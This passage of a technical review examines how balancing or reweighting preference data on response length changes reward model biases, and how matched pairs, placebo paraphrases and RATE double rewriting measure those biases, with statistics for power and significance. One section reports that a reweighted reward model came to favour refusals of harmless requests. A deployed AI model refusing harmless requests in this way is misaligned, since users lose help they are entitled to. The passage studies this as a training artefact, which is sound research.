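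The re-pairing method, which adds pairs made from responses to different prompts, lowered the correlation between length and reward on RLCD to 0.43 and left accuracy at 80%. About a third of the correlation could therefore be removed without making the model worse at predicting the labels, which is evidence against the idea that all of it was legitimate. Yet the policy trained on this reward model wrote longer answers than the policy trained on the ordinary reward model (112 tokens versus 94), so the correlation among sampled responses was again a poor predictor of the policy's behavior.

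Bu and colleagues also found that some correlation with length remained when they tested their reward models outside WebGPT, the dataset they had balanced. On RM-static, a collection of human-labelled dialogues from Anthropic's preference data, the correlation was 0.66 for the ordinary model and 0.32 for the balanced one, with almost the same accuracy (63.4% and 63.3%). Both models were trained on human labels, and RLCD took its prompts from the same Anthropic data, so synthetic labels may not fully explain RLCD's resistance to balancing. Perhaps longer replies tend to contain more of what people value in a conversation. Padding RLCD replies without changing their content would help separate these explanations, but neither study tried it.

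### The same balancing with another model

Bu and colleagues repeated the procedure on WebGPT with Vicuna 7B, a chat model derived from Llama 2. The correlation between length and score fell from 0.51 to −0.11, much as it had for Singhal and colleagues. But accuracy fell only from 62.2% to 59.1%, so this reward model kept considerably more of its ability to predict preferences than theirs did.

Bu and colleagues also report failure rates for "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral" queries. Despite these names, they sorted the data by which response had won, not by whether the prompt called for a long answer. A pair is length-neutral if the chosen response was shorter than the rejected one and length-sensitive otherwise. A question that needs a long explanation therefore counts as length-neutral if the longer of its two answers was wrong and the annotator rejected it.

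| | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, "length-sensitive" pairs | 19.5% | 44.3% |
| Failure rate, "length-neutral" pairs | 64.2% | 37.2% |

Failures on the length-sensitive pairs more than doubled. The original rate was low partly because the group was defined in a way that lets a model get nearly all of these pairs right by always picking the longer response. The balanced model's failure rate is 7 points higher on these pairs than on the others. Balancing may have mildly overcorrected, or the content of these pairs may be harder to judge.

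If the test set contained equal numbers of the two kinds of pair, these failure rates would give the original model an accuracy of 58.2% and the balanced one 59.2%. The 3.2-point loss therefore arises because the longer answer is preferred in most of the test pairs, and there is no sign that the smaller training set made the model worse overall. Whether the drop is a real loss depends on how much of the annotators' preference for longer answers a reward model should learn.

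The policy results are less favorable to balancing. The policy trained on the balanced reward model averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the starting policy and 261 for the ordinary one. With GPT-4o as the judge, it won 25% of comparisons with the ordinary policy, lost 45%, and tied the rest. On the length-sensitive data it won 20% and lost 56%, and even on the length-neutral data it won 30% and lost 34%.

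The balanced policy's answers were shorter than the starting policy's and worse than the ordinary policy's, which is the clearest sign that ordinary balancing overcorrected. GPT-4o may also have a length bias, but that can't easily explain the whole result, because the starting policy wrote longer answers than the balanced one and did worse against the same opponent, winning 16% and losing 50%.

A shift to another feature could also have contributed. For example, shorter answers may have lost their hedges and become overconfident. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 studies and list both balancing studies among five in which true quality fell in some setting. They found that none of the 30 reported enough about other features to establish that a correction had removed a bias rather than moved it to another feature.

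### Reweighting past the point of balance

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on the Skywork pairs. Their length-only run was a baseline for a more elaborate method. Let z be the chosen response's word count minus the rejected one's, measured in standard deviations from the average difference. The weight on a pair was

ρ = 0.966 − 2.47z, for z between −1 and 1,

and pairs outside that range kept a weight of 1. The 0.966 is the average weight from the main method. The slope of 2.47 is the standard deviation of that method's weights, 0.563, divided by 0.228, the size of their correlation with the length difference. Dividing by such a small correlation is what makes the formula so steep. A pair with z = 0.3 gets a weight of 0.23 and one with z = −0.3 gets 1.71, a ratio of more than seven to one. In the worked example with lists, a ratio of three to two was enough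 to even out a 60–40 split.

Above z = 0.39 the weight is negative, in which case the paper's convention is to swap the chosen and rejected labels and use the weight's absolute value. A pair at z = 1 would then count one and a half times with its label reversed. Training would go well beyond balancing and push the score of the shorter, rejected response above that of the longer, chosen one.

The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench, which compares right and wrong answers written in plainer and more elaborate styles, and on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

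| | Style favours the right answer | Styles match | Style favours the wrong answer | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Length-only weights | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |
| Main method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |

On RM-Bench, the original model was 45.6 points more accurate when the right answer had the more elaborate style than when the wrong answer did. With length-only weights, this gap reversed, and the model was 25.7 points less accurate when the right answer was the more elaborate one. RM-Bench varies both length and Markdown formatting, and these averages don't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

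Accuracy also fell by 3.3 points when both responses had the same style, where a style preference can't affect the result. The model therefore seems to have become slightly worse at judging content, perhaps because of the reversed labels. The dataset kept every pair, so a smaller dataset is not the obvious explanation, although weights close to zero reduce the effective amount of data.

Wang and colleagues point out that a gentler slope might give a better trade-off. This single, untuned run shows that reweighting on length can severely overcorrect, but it gives little evidence about the effect of balancing the same data correctly.

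### Different effects on different prompts

The main method estimates how raising each pair's weight would change the reward model's loss on the three parts of RM-Bench. It then picks weights that should raise the loss where style favours the right answer and lower it where style favours the wrong one. A pair's weight tends to be lower the more words the chosen response has than the rejected one (correlation −0.23), so the reweighting shifts the data in the same direction as length balancing, though it is a different method. Among pairs of similar length, the weights had almost no correlation with lists or headings. The figures below are averages over five training runs, before and after reweighting.

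| Type of prompt | Style favours the right answer | Style favours the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% → 65.5% | 29.9% → 65.9% |
| Code | 73.0% → 73.2% | 29.1% → 29.4% |
| Mathematics | 88.7% → 77.3% | 21.4% → 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% → 92.8% | 96.9% → 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 96.3% → 52.2% | 74.9% → 89.1% |

The same weights removed the style gap in chat, narrowed it in mathematics, left it unchanged in code and reversed it for harmless requests that sound harmful. The overall averages, 73.6% and 56.6% after reweighting, suggest a moderate residual bias, which describes only the mathematics prompts reasonably well.

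Accuracy fell most, by 44.1 points, on harmless requests such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal. After reweighting, the model scored the full answer above a shorter or plainer refusal only about half the time. Losing a style shortcut can't explain the whole drop, because accuracy also fell by 16.8 points when the answer and the refusal had the same style. Reweighting had also raised the model's scores for refusals relative to full answers.

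Wang and colleagues traced the loss to the 2,112 pairs in which a full answer is preferred to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights, which trained the model to prefer the refusal. Pairs with a similar length gap but no refusal had an average weight of 0.56. Length therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the reduction, and the rest is specific to refusals.

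To test the explanation, they set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained five times. Although the pairs make up less than 3% of the data, restoring their weights cut the 44.1-point loss to 13.3 points and the 16.8-point loss to 4.5. Accuracy on misleading styles still rose overall, by 14.6 points compared with 14.2 before the change.

Of the results from changed training data, this one comes closest to showing shifted bias, because the model's preference for refusals grew even when style was matched. It doesn't contradict the additive arithmetic, which requires weights that depend only on the length difference, because the weights here depended on more than that. Strict length balancing would still lower the weight of many of the same pairs, so it makes sense to check those pairs first.

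Safety data can also have the opposite length pattern from the rest of a dataset. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data and found a correlation with length of about −0.3, presumably because refusals are often both short and harmless. Pooling such pairs with ordinary requests can hide two opposite imbalances, as in the earlier example of how-to and factual questions.

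### The same data with different base models

Bu and colleagues also tried balancing with two other base models. The remaining correlation was 0.12 with Llama 3 8B and −0.04 with Vicuna 13B, compared with −0.11 for Vicuna 7B. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points with Llama 3 8B and 5.7 points with Vicuna 13B. These differences are small, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so some may be noise.

Wang and colleagues' results vary more. They used the weights computed for Gemma 2 9B to train other models on the same pairs. When style favoured the wrong answer, accuracy rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, which kept most of its style bias. The models also had different learning rates, so architecture may not be the only reason for the difference. Whatever the reason, a developer who changes the base model has to measure the remaining bias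 again, even if the dataset is the same.

### Separating the effect of balancing from the loss of data

Balancing length by dropping pairs also shrinks the dataset. If the shorter response wins 44.3% of pairs, as in WebGPT, a balanced subset can contain at most about 89% of the data. The limits are 81% for Stack and 74% for RLCD, and matching within bins usually removes more pairs. A reward model trained on fewer pairs may be less accurate and may also rely more on whatever is easiest to learn, including lists or length itself.

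Training a control model on a random subset of the original data, equal in size to the balanced subset, isolates the effect of balancing. The control keeps the original length imbalance, so anything it loses relative to a model trained on the full dataset is due to having less data. The difference between the control and the balanced model is due to the balancing.

Suppose that formatting a response as a list raises its score by 0.30 under a reward model trained on all the data, 0.38 under one trained on a random subset the size of the balanced one, and 0.50 under one trained on the balanced subset. Of the 0.20 increase between the full and balanced data, 0.08 comes from having less data, leaving 0.12. Some of that 0.12 could come from a change in the mix of prompts rather than from balancing on length. Training on a second random subset with the balanced subset's mix of prompts would show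 how much.

None of the three studies trained a control model on a random subset of the data. The closest comparison is Singhal and colleagues' run on about half of each dataset, selected for low confidence. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points on WebGPT and 2.8 on RLCD, compared with 8.9 and 6.9 after balancing, so the size of the dataset probably isn't the main reason balancing lowered accuracy on those two. On Stack, however, accuracy fell by 10.5 points in the half-size run and 8.1 after balancing. Selecting pairs by confidence may have removed the most informative ones, so this run can't replace a random subset.

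Reweighting needs a different control, because every pair stays in the data. The developer can shuffle the weights among the pairs, which preserves their spread and the number of reversed labels but removes their link with length. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, although they tested one side effect by restoring the refusal pairs. If the developer adds counterfactual pairs, as Kim and colleagues do, the control should receive the same number of extra pairs from the same source, without the change in length.

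Each version also needs several training runs. Across Wang and colleagues' five runs with the main method, accuracy on harmless requests where style favoured the right answer had a standard deviation of 8.9 points. A difference of that size between one balanced model and one control would be very weak evidence that balancing had an effect.

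## How to build matched pairs that change one feature

Matched pairs can measure a reward model's sensitivity to lists, citations and confident wording, which the three balancing studies left out. A matched pair is two versions of one response that differ, as far as possible, in a single surface feature. If the reward model's score is a sum of contributions, the shared contributions cancel out, and the difference between the two scores is the weight on that feature. The developer chooses a feature, edits a few hundred responses to change it (the hardest step), checks that the edits preserved the content, scores both versions and summarises the differences.

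### Choosing a feature and a direction

Defining the feature narrowly makes the edit easier to check. For example, "the same sentences as bullet points" is clearer than "more structured", which could mean bullet points, headings or a better order of ideas. After balancing on length, the developer should probe length itself and the features that tend to vary with it. These include hedging, which adds words, and siding with the user, since Lamparth and colleagues found that responses that did so were shorter. Matched pairs only test features that somebody has thought of, but *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for others.

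The developer can add a feature, such as a list, to responses that lack it or remove it from responses that have it. The two directions can give different estimates of the feature's effect on reward, because responses that already contain a list often answer prompts that suit one. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found substantial differences between the two in *RATE*. Adding lists to plain answers is the more relevant test if the worry is that a policy will learn to add lists.

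The prompts also have to suit the feature. A response can't agree with a user who has expressed no view, so Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 queries containing an opinion to test for flattery. Reweighting had different effects on chat, code, mathematics and refusals, so each type of prompt needs enough pairs to be measured separately.

### Editing by rule

A short script is enough for some edits. For example, deleting the asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown leaves every word in place. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built pairs for six patterns, including bold text, lists and links. They collected responses from seven open models, selected those that contained a given pattern, and removed that pattern.

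In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a template to test hedging. One version reads "The answer is" followed by the answer, and the other puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the same sentence. The hedge adds seven words, so a response with a one-word answer grows from four words to eleven. A reward model that had learned to penalise length would therefore score the hedged version lower even if hedging itself had no effect. Adding a neutral seven-word opening to the unhedged version, such as "Here is my response to your question", gives a better comparison because both versions are then the same length.

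Removing list formatting can also make a response harder to read, because bullet points are often fragments that make poor prose when joined. The reward model may then prefer the list version for its readability.

### Editing with a language model

Agreement and jargon can't be changed with a simple rule, so researchers usually have a language model rewrite the response. For example, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes a test set built with Gemini 2.0 Flash and a separate prompt template for each bias. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else". Even so, their published examples show that a rewriter often changes something else.

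One answer about video games began in lower case and had loose punctuation. GPT-4o tidied it up as well as making it longer, and the answer's score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When asked for a more negative version of a reply about a criminal justice degree, the rewriter changed "able to" provide into "unable to" provide, which altered the factual claim as well as the tone. When a response was phrased as a question, the rewriter often answered it.

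Longer versions can also contain more information. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate their length edit with a sentence on the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a suggestion to jog or cycle for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol. A reader could reasonably prefer it for those details.

Citations raise the same difficulty. Adding a real reference also lets the reader check the claim, and adding an invented one makes the response false. One way to avoid this is to give the source in both versions, as a formatted citation in one and in ordinary words in the other. The pair then tests the effect of citation formatting while keeping the information the same.

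After length balancing, the most troublesome side effect of an edit is a change in length, because the reward models being compared score length differently. Suppose turning prose into a list adds 20 words. With the original weights from the basil example, the list version scores 0.42 higher. If balancing removes the length weight and leaves the list weight unchanged, the gap falls to 0.30, and the bias towards lists seems to have weakened. If balancing removes the length weight but raises the list weight to 0.42, the gap stays the same and the shift goes unnoticed.

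The developer can ask for equal length in the rewriting prompt, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do in one of their prompts for vague and specific answers. If small differences in length remain, the developer can regress each pair's score difference on its length difference. The intercept estimates the effect of the list at equal length.

### Checking that the content is unchanged

A script can compare the two versions on every feature that should have stayed the same. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses counts that are easy to reuse for this, including the number of characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. The script can also flag any number, name or link that appears in only one version.

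Automatic measures of meaning are less reliable. For some edits, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between embeddings of the original and edited text, and retried edits that scored lower. This rules out badly garbled text, but a sentence that has lost the word "not" would probably pass.

People therefore need to read a sample of the pairs. They should see the two versions in random order, without knowing which was edited or which the reward model preferred, and say whether either makes a claim that the other lacks. The developer then drops the pairs that fail this check before looking at any scores, and reports how many there were. If the rewriter fails mainly on long or technical answers, the remaining pairs provide little evidence about such answers.

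Reading the pairs can also reveal mistakes in the instructions. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' appendix, the prompt for turning a structured answer back into a plain one is identical to the flattery prompt, an instruction to remove language that agrees with the user. This is probably a printing error, but a rewriter that received this prompt would have left the lists in place.

### Placebo paraphrases

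Even a faithful paraphrase can change a reward model's score. Wu and colleagues had Llama 3 70B paraphrase prompts and responses from a standard benchmark. The accuracy of an ordinary reward model fell by 5.0 points on chat prompts and 11.8 on safety prompts, even though paraphrasing should not change which response is better. Fein and colleagues found that reward models give higher or lower scores to the writing styles of particular language models, so using a language model whose style scores highly as the rewriter would raise the score of almost any text it edited.

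A placebo measures how much rewriting alone changes the score. The same rewriter paraphrases each response without adding the feature, and the developer compares the edited version with this paraphrase instead of the original. For example, if the original scores 1.0, the paraphrase 1.2 and the list version 1.5, the list accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5-point rise and rewriting accounts for the other 0.2. The paraphrase should match the edited version in length. Repeating the test with another rewriter shows whether the result depends on one model's style.

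*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to a reward model's internal representations, rather than its scores, for verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks. For formatting and confidence, it uses rewrites in both directions. It also uses a separate variable for changes common to all the rewrites, so that the general effect of rewriting isn't mistaken for a preference about confidence or length.

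### RATE and double rewriting

Reber and colleagues' method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), rewrites each response twice and ignores the original's score. Let Re(y, 1) be response y after the rewriter has added the feature, and Re(y, 0) the response after the rewriter has removed it. For a response that starts without the feature, RATE computes

r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

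The rewriter adds a list, for example, and then takes it out again. For a response that starts with the feature, the order is reversed:

r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0)).

In both expressions, the version with the feature comes first, and both versions have been through the rewriter. Averaging the first expression over the responses that began without the feature gives the effect of adding it, and averaging the second over the responses that began with the feature gives the effect of having it. The overall estimate is the mean across all responses.

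Reber and colleagues prove that these averages are correct in expectation under two main assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must have the same distribution in both directions, and their effect on the score must add to the effects of the feature and the unchanged content. The unintended changes then contribute the same amount on average to the scores of both versions, so subtraction removes their contribution. For example, if GPT-4o always corrects typos, RATE compares two corrected texts.

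The RATE paper tests its method on film reviews, with typos added only to those that begin with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward, so the true effect should be close to zero. In one example, the original review scored −7.6 and both rewritten versions scored −5.6. Comparing the original with its first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate grew more negative as the typos became more common, while RATE's stayed near zero.

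Another test used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should again be about zero. As the researchers made long reviews more likely to be positive, a plain comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect. Both rewriting methods stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted. A third test measured the effect of helpfulness on a real reward model, and RATE's estimate was again the most stable as the mix of data changed.

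Comparing two rewrites, instead of an original and its rewrite, can greatly change the estimated effect of length. The paper prints eight randomly sampled answers from a forum for simple explanations, with scores between about 0.08 and 0.17. When each original is compared with its rewrite, the longer version scores higher in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer one scores higher in only five cases, and the average difference is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate length bias, but the full results also showed much smaller length effects with RATE than with a plain comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mostly an artefact of such plain comparisons. The correlations in the balancing studies have the same weakness because they came from ordinary sampled responses.

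Adding a list usually adds words and removing one usually removes them, which breaks RATE's assumption that unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the edit. RATE's estimate of the list's effect would therefore include the effect of the extra words. The validation tests didn't include a side effect of this kind. Double rewriting removes the rewriter's general traces, but the developer still has to match the versions in length.

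One version in each pair has also been rewritten once and the other twice. If each rewrite makes the text a little smoother, the twice-rewritten version gains an advantage. That version lacks the feature when the original response is plain and has it when the original is a list, so using equal numbers of each should roughly cancel the advantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied RATE in only one direction, so the advantage does not cancel in their results.

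Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost Reber and colleagues about $60.

### Scoring the pairs and reporting the result

The reward model scores both versions with the same prompt. If it has a limit on input length, pairs that exceed the limit have to be removed, because otherwise the model may score the longer version without its ending. Reber and colleagues dropped texts longer than 512 tokens from their test with the sentiment classifier.

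The win rate is the share of pairs in which the version with the feature scores higher. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which makes 50% the neutral value. Win rates are easy to read but don't measure the size of the preference. A reward model that adds 0.01 points for every list has a win rate of 100%, yet that bonus would rarely decide which of several candidate responses scores highest.

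The mean score difference measures the size of the effect, but a developer can't always compare raw differences across reward models, because their scores may have different scales. Dividing the mean difference by the standard deviation of the model's scores gives a standardised effect, similar to the Cohen's d that Reber and colleagues report. If lists add 0.3 points on average and scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.2. The standard deviation should come from the same set of responses for every model.

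Standardising the score difference can mislead when balancing weakens the model. A reward model that has learned little gives most responses similar scores, so a raw difference of 0.3 points becomes a larger standardised effect. The raw difference is therefore worth reporting too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 0.3 corresponds directly to a predicted 57% chance of being preferred.

### Measuring a shift

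A 66% win rate for lists after balancing could reflect a bias that existed before balancing. To measure a shift, the developer trains the original, balanced and random-subset models with several random seeds each (a seed fixes the order of the data and other random choices in training), then runs the same pairs through all of them. The invented figures below are average win rates over five runs, and both balanced datasets are the same size.

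| Training data | 50 extra words | List | Hedge | Placebo paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64% | 60% | 38% | 51% |
| Random subset | 63% | 62% | 37% | 50% |
| Balanced on length | 50% | 66% | 31% | 51% |
| Balanced on lists | 68% | 50% | 38% | 50% |

Balancing on length removed the preference for extra words, but the win rate for lists rose by six points, compared with two in the random subset, and hedged answers did worse than before. Balancing on lists instead strengthened the preference for length. The placebo column is steady, so it is unlikely that the models simply differ in how they react to rewritten text.

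Published comparisons rarely have all these controls. Zhang and colleagues ran their pairs on FsfairX, an open reward model, and on OffsetBias, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data meant to correct several biases. The win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, while the win rate for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. Reber and colleagues compared the same two models with RATE and concluded that OffsetBias had improved less on length than it first seemed and might penalise complexity. Both studies compare a model before and after a change in training data, but the change wasn't length balancing. They also had only one model of each kind and no control fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary data.

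Before trusting a probe, the developer can check it on cases with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model. Similarly, the developer can compare two groups of training runs on the same data, where the probe should find no consistent shift. The developer can also check that the probe detects a bias added on purpose. Zhang and colleagues added pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7% of the training data, and the list win rate rose from 51% to 77.5%.

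### A worked example with 800 pairs

In this example, two reward models score the same 800 list pairs. The model trained on the original data scores the list version higher in 480 pairs, and the model trained on the balanced data does so in 528.

| | List wins after balancing | Plain version wins after balancing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List wins before balancing | 408 | 72 | 480 |
| Plain version wins before balancing | 120 | 200 | 320 |
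| Total | 528 | 272 | 800 |

The two models agree on 608 pairs, which carry no information about the direction of change. Of the other 192 verdicts, 120 move towards the list and 72 move away. If balancing had made no difference, moves in each direction would be equally likely. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

z = (120 − 72) / √(120 + 72) ≈ 3.5.

Chance would produce a result this extreme about once in 2,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the six-point rise runs from 2.6 to 9.4 points. Treating the two win rates as coming from separate sets of pairs would give a z of only 2.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the differences question by question to avoid this loss of sensitivity. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the less sensitive calculation for changes after fine-tuning, and with about 100 pairs per feature, their intervals were roughly 20 to 30 points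 wide.

The McNemar's test result applies only to these two trained models. It means they would almost certainly still differ on a fresh sample of pairs. It doesn't show whether balancing caused the difference, because two models trained on identical data with different seeds could also differ by six points and produce the same z.

When estimating how balancing the data changes the list win rate, each training run counts as one observation. Suppose five runs on the original data give list win rates of 57, 59, 60, 61 and 63%, and five on the balanced data give 61, 64, 66, 68 and 71%. The averages differ by six points, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 points. If list win rates had the 8.9-point standard deviation seen on harmless requests in the reweighting experiment, detecting a six-point shift with 80% power would take about 35 runs on each dataset.

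### How many pairs to build

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. To detect a 55% win rate against the neutral 50%, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / 0.05² ≈ 780 pairs.

Detecting a 60% win rate takes about 200 pairs, the number Zhang and colleagues built for each pattern. With 100 pairs, the win rate would have to be about 64% to be detected. The number needed to detect a shift in the win rate also depends on how many verdicts change. If 24% of verdicts change, as in the worked example, detecting a six-point shift takes about 520 pairs and a three-point shift about 2,100.

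These figures assume independent pairs, but five edits of the same response are not independent. Counting them as five pairs makes the result look more certain than it is. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes a standard remedy, which is to resample whole questions with all their variants when computing confidence intervals.

Testing many features also produces false positives. With 20 probes and no real shifts, one result on average will be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026) reports that in a public comparison of language models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.25% for 20 probes. The worked example would still be significant at that threshold.

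Failing to find a shift is not evidence that there was none. To show that any shift is too small to matter, the developer decides in advance how large a shift would matter, say five points, and checks that the whole confidence interval for the shift lies between −5 and +5.

### Whether the preference is unwanted

Matched pairs can show that a reward model prefers lists, but not whether that preference is justified. If lists make instructions easier to follow, a 60% win rate for lists could be right. Deciding this requires human judgments on the same pairs.

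Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. Their four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. The models' average is about 10 percentage points above the neutral 50%, but about 26 points above the human rate. The researchers also report how often the model and the human majority disagree on individual pairs, because equal win rates can hide disagreement. For example, a model and a group of annotators could each choose the version with a list half the time, but for different prompts.

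Human verdicts are also noisy. Agreement between annotators on the length pairs was 71.9%, counting a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so about five in six majorities were two to one, even after the researchers excluded ties and three-way splits. Some of the measured disagreement between models and people comes from this noise, which more judgments per pair would reduce.

Collecting more judgments won't help if annotators like a feature for the wrong reason. They may enjoy being agreed with or trust a confident tone, and a reward model that matched their preferences exactly would have the same weakness. For those features, it makes sense to ask annotators with relevant knowledge which version is more accurate or useful, as well as which they prefer.

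## What matched pairs show for lists, confident tone, citations and agreement

Researchers have mostly used matched pairs to test finished reward models. These tests show which preferences could remain or grow after a developer balances the data on length, but they don't show that balancing caused any of them. In separate studies, Zhang and colleagues and Bharadwaj and colleagues also retrained reward models on altered data. This comes closer to testing the effect of balancing, although neither group balanced a whole dataset on length.

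### Lists and bold text

In an early systematic study of format preferences other than length, Zhang and colleagues gave seven raters 200 matched pairs per pattern. The table shows how often each rater preferred the version with the pattern.

| Rater | How it judges | Bold | Lists | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | One score per response | 95.5% | 68.5% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias | One score per response | 77.5% | 84% | 62% |
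| ArmoRM | Scores several qualities and combines them | 98% | 50.5% | 27% |
| Zephyr | Implicit score from a trained policy | 37.5% | 50% | 58% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | Compares two responses directly | 97% | 93.5% | 84.75% |
| Skywork-Critic | Writes a verdict | 99.25% | 88.75% | 75% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | AI judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 87.25% |

Zephyr is a policy trained directly on preference pairs. Its score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after that training to its probability before.

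With 200 pairs, a rater with no preference would usually fall within seven percentage points of 50%. By that standard, ArmoRM and Zephyr are neutral on lists, and the other five favour lists. But ArmoRM strongly prefers bold text and prefers responses without links, so neutrality on lists doesn't imply neutrality on formatting in general.

Removing bold formatting doesn't change the words in a response, so a preference for length can't explain much of the bold version's 95.5% win rate. Balancing preference data on length should therefore do little to reduce a reward model's preference for bold text.

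Zhang and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM has less format bias because it scores qualities that have little to do with format. In UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 rated helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following separately, preferred and other responses differed less in format than in datasets with a single overall judgment. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation for this. Zephyr, which was trained on data from UltraFeedback, is the only rater in the table that doesn't favour bold text. The models compared differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the labelling procedure matters.

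A format preference can also reverse a judgement about content. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two responses correctly work out the shadow of a 60-metre building. GPT-4 preferred the second, which set out the mathematics more rigorously. When the researchers put parts of the first response in bold, GPT-4 preferred the first instead. They chose the example to illustrate the effect, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

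### Lists that people also prefer

The four reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study preferred the more structured version of a response 89.5% of the time. This was their strongest preference among the five features tested, compared with 60.1% for longer versions. The 89.5% figure depends on the mistaken rewriting prompt in the paper's appendix being only a printing error.

Human annotators preferred the structured versions about as often as the models did. The models disagreed with the human majority on only 12.6% of these pairs, the lowest rate for any feature. Much of that agreement arises because both groups nearly always chose the list. If each chose it 89.5% of the time, independently of the other, they would still disagree on only about 19% of pairs. The low disagreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the reward models can tell which questions suit a list.

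A 50% preference rate is not always the right target. The models scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, which is close to neutral, but people preferred it only 20.9% of the time. The models had not learned people's dislike of jargon, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs.

The models also preferred vague answers about 61% of the time, but lists may account for part of this. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer has eight labelled headings, while the specific answer is ordinary prose. The rewriting prompt specified similar length but not similar formatting. A developer who finds that a balanced reward model favours vague answers should therefore check the answers' formatting before concluding that vagueness is the cause.

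On the matched pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with the human ones. They conclude that reward models may turn modest patterns in their training data, such as the 65.5% win rate for lists in the Skywork pairs, into much stronger preferences.

The rise from 65.5% to 89.5% doesn't show that the reward model amplified the preference for lists, because the two rates measure different things. The pairs in the training data also differ in content, and these other differences often outweigh a moderate preference for lists. In a perfect matched pair, nothing else differs, so a reward model that had learned exactly the 65.5% preference would add 0.64 points for a list (the corresponding log-odds) and prefer the list version every time. To show amplification, a developer would have to compare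 the average score difference with 0.64, after allowing for length and other features in the training pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also fine-tuned reward models on their added pairs, which penalised one feature at a time. They measured how much this changed the models' preference for the version with more of that feature and the models' disagreement with the human majority.

| Feature penalised | Change in preference (points) | 95% interval | Change in disagreement (points) | 95% interval |
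|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | −10.0 | −20.2 to 0.2 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −29.7 to −0.7 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −39.1 to −12.5 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Agreement | −7.9 | −22.8 to 6.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −43.2 to −16.5 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

The correction brought the models closer to people on jargon and vagueness. On lists, the estimate suggests it moved them further away, as one would expect when the model's preference for lists already matched people's before fine-tuning. The interval around that estimate is too wide to rule out an improvement.

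The run on length added 1,000 pairs in which a lengthened response lost, which resembles balancing by adding pairs. Testing the same model on the list and agreement pairs could have shown whether its bias had shifted to those features. The published results cover only each fine-tuned model's preference for the feature it was corrected for and its overall benchmark accuracy, which barely changed.

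### How little data a format preference needs

Zhang and colleagues tested how easily a reward model learns to prefer a format. They built a dataset from UltraFeedback, deleted every sample that contained bold text or a list, and trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B. In further runs, they added a few matched pairs in which the version with bold text or a list was chosen.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold after adding bold pairs | Win rate for lists after adding list pairs |
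|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
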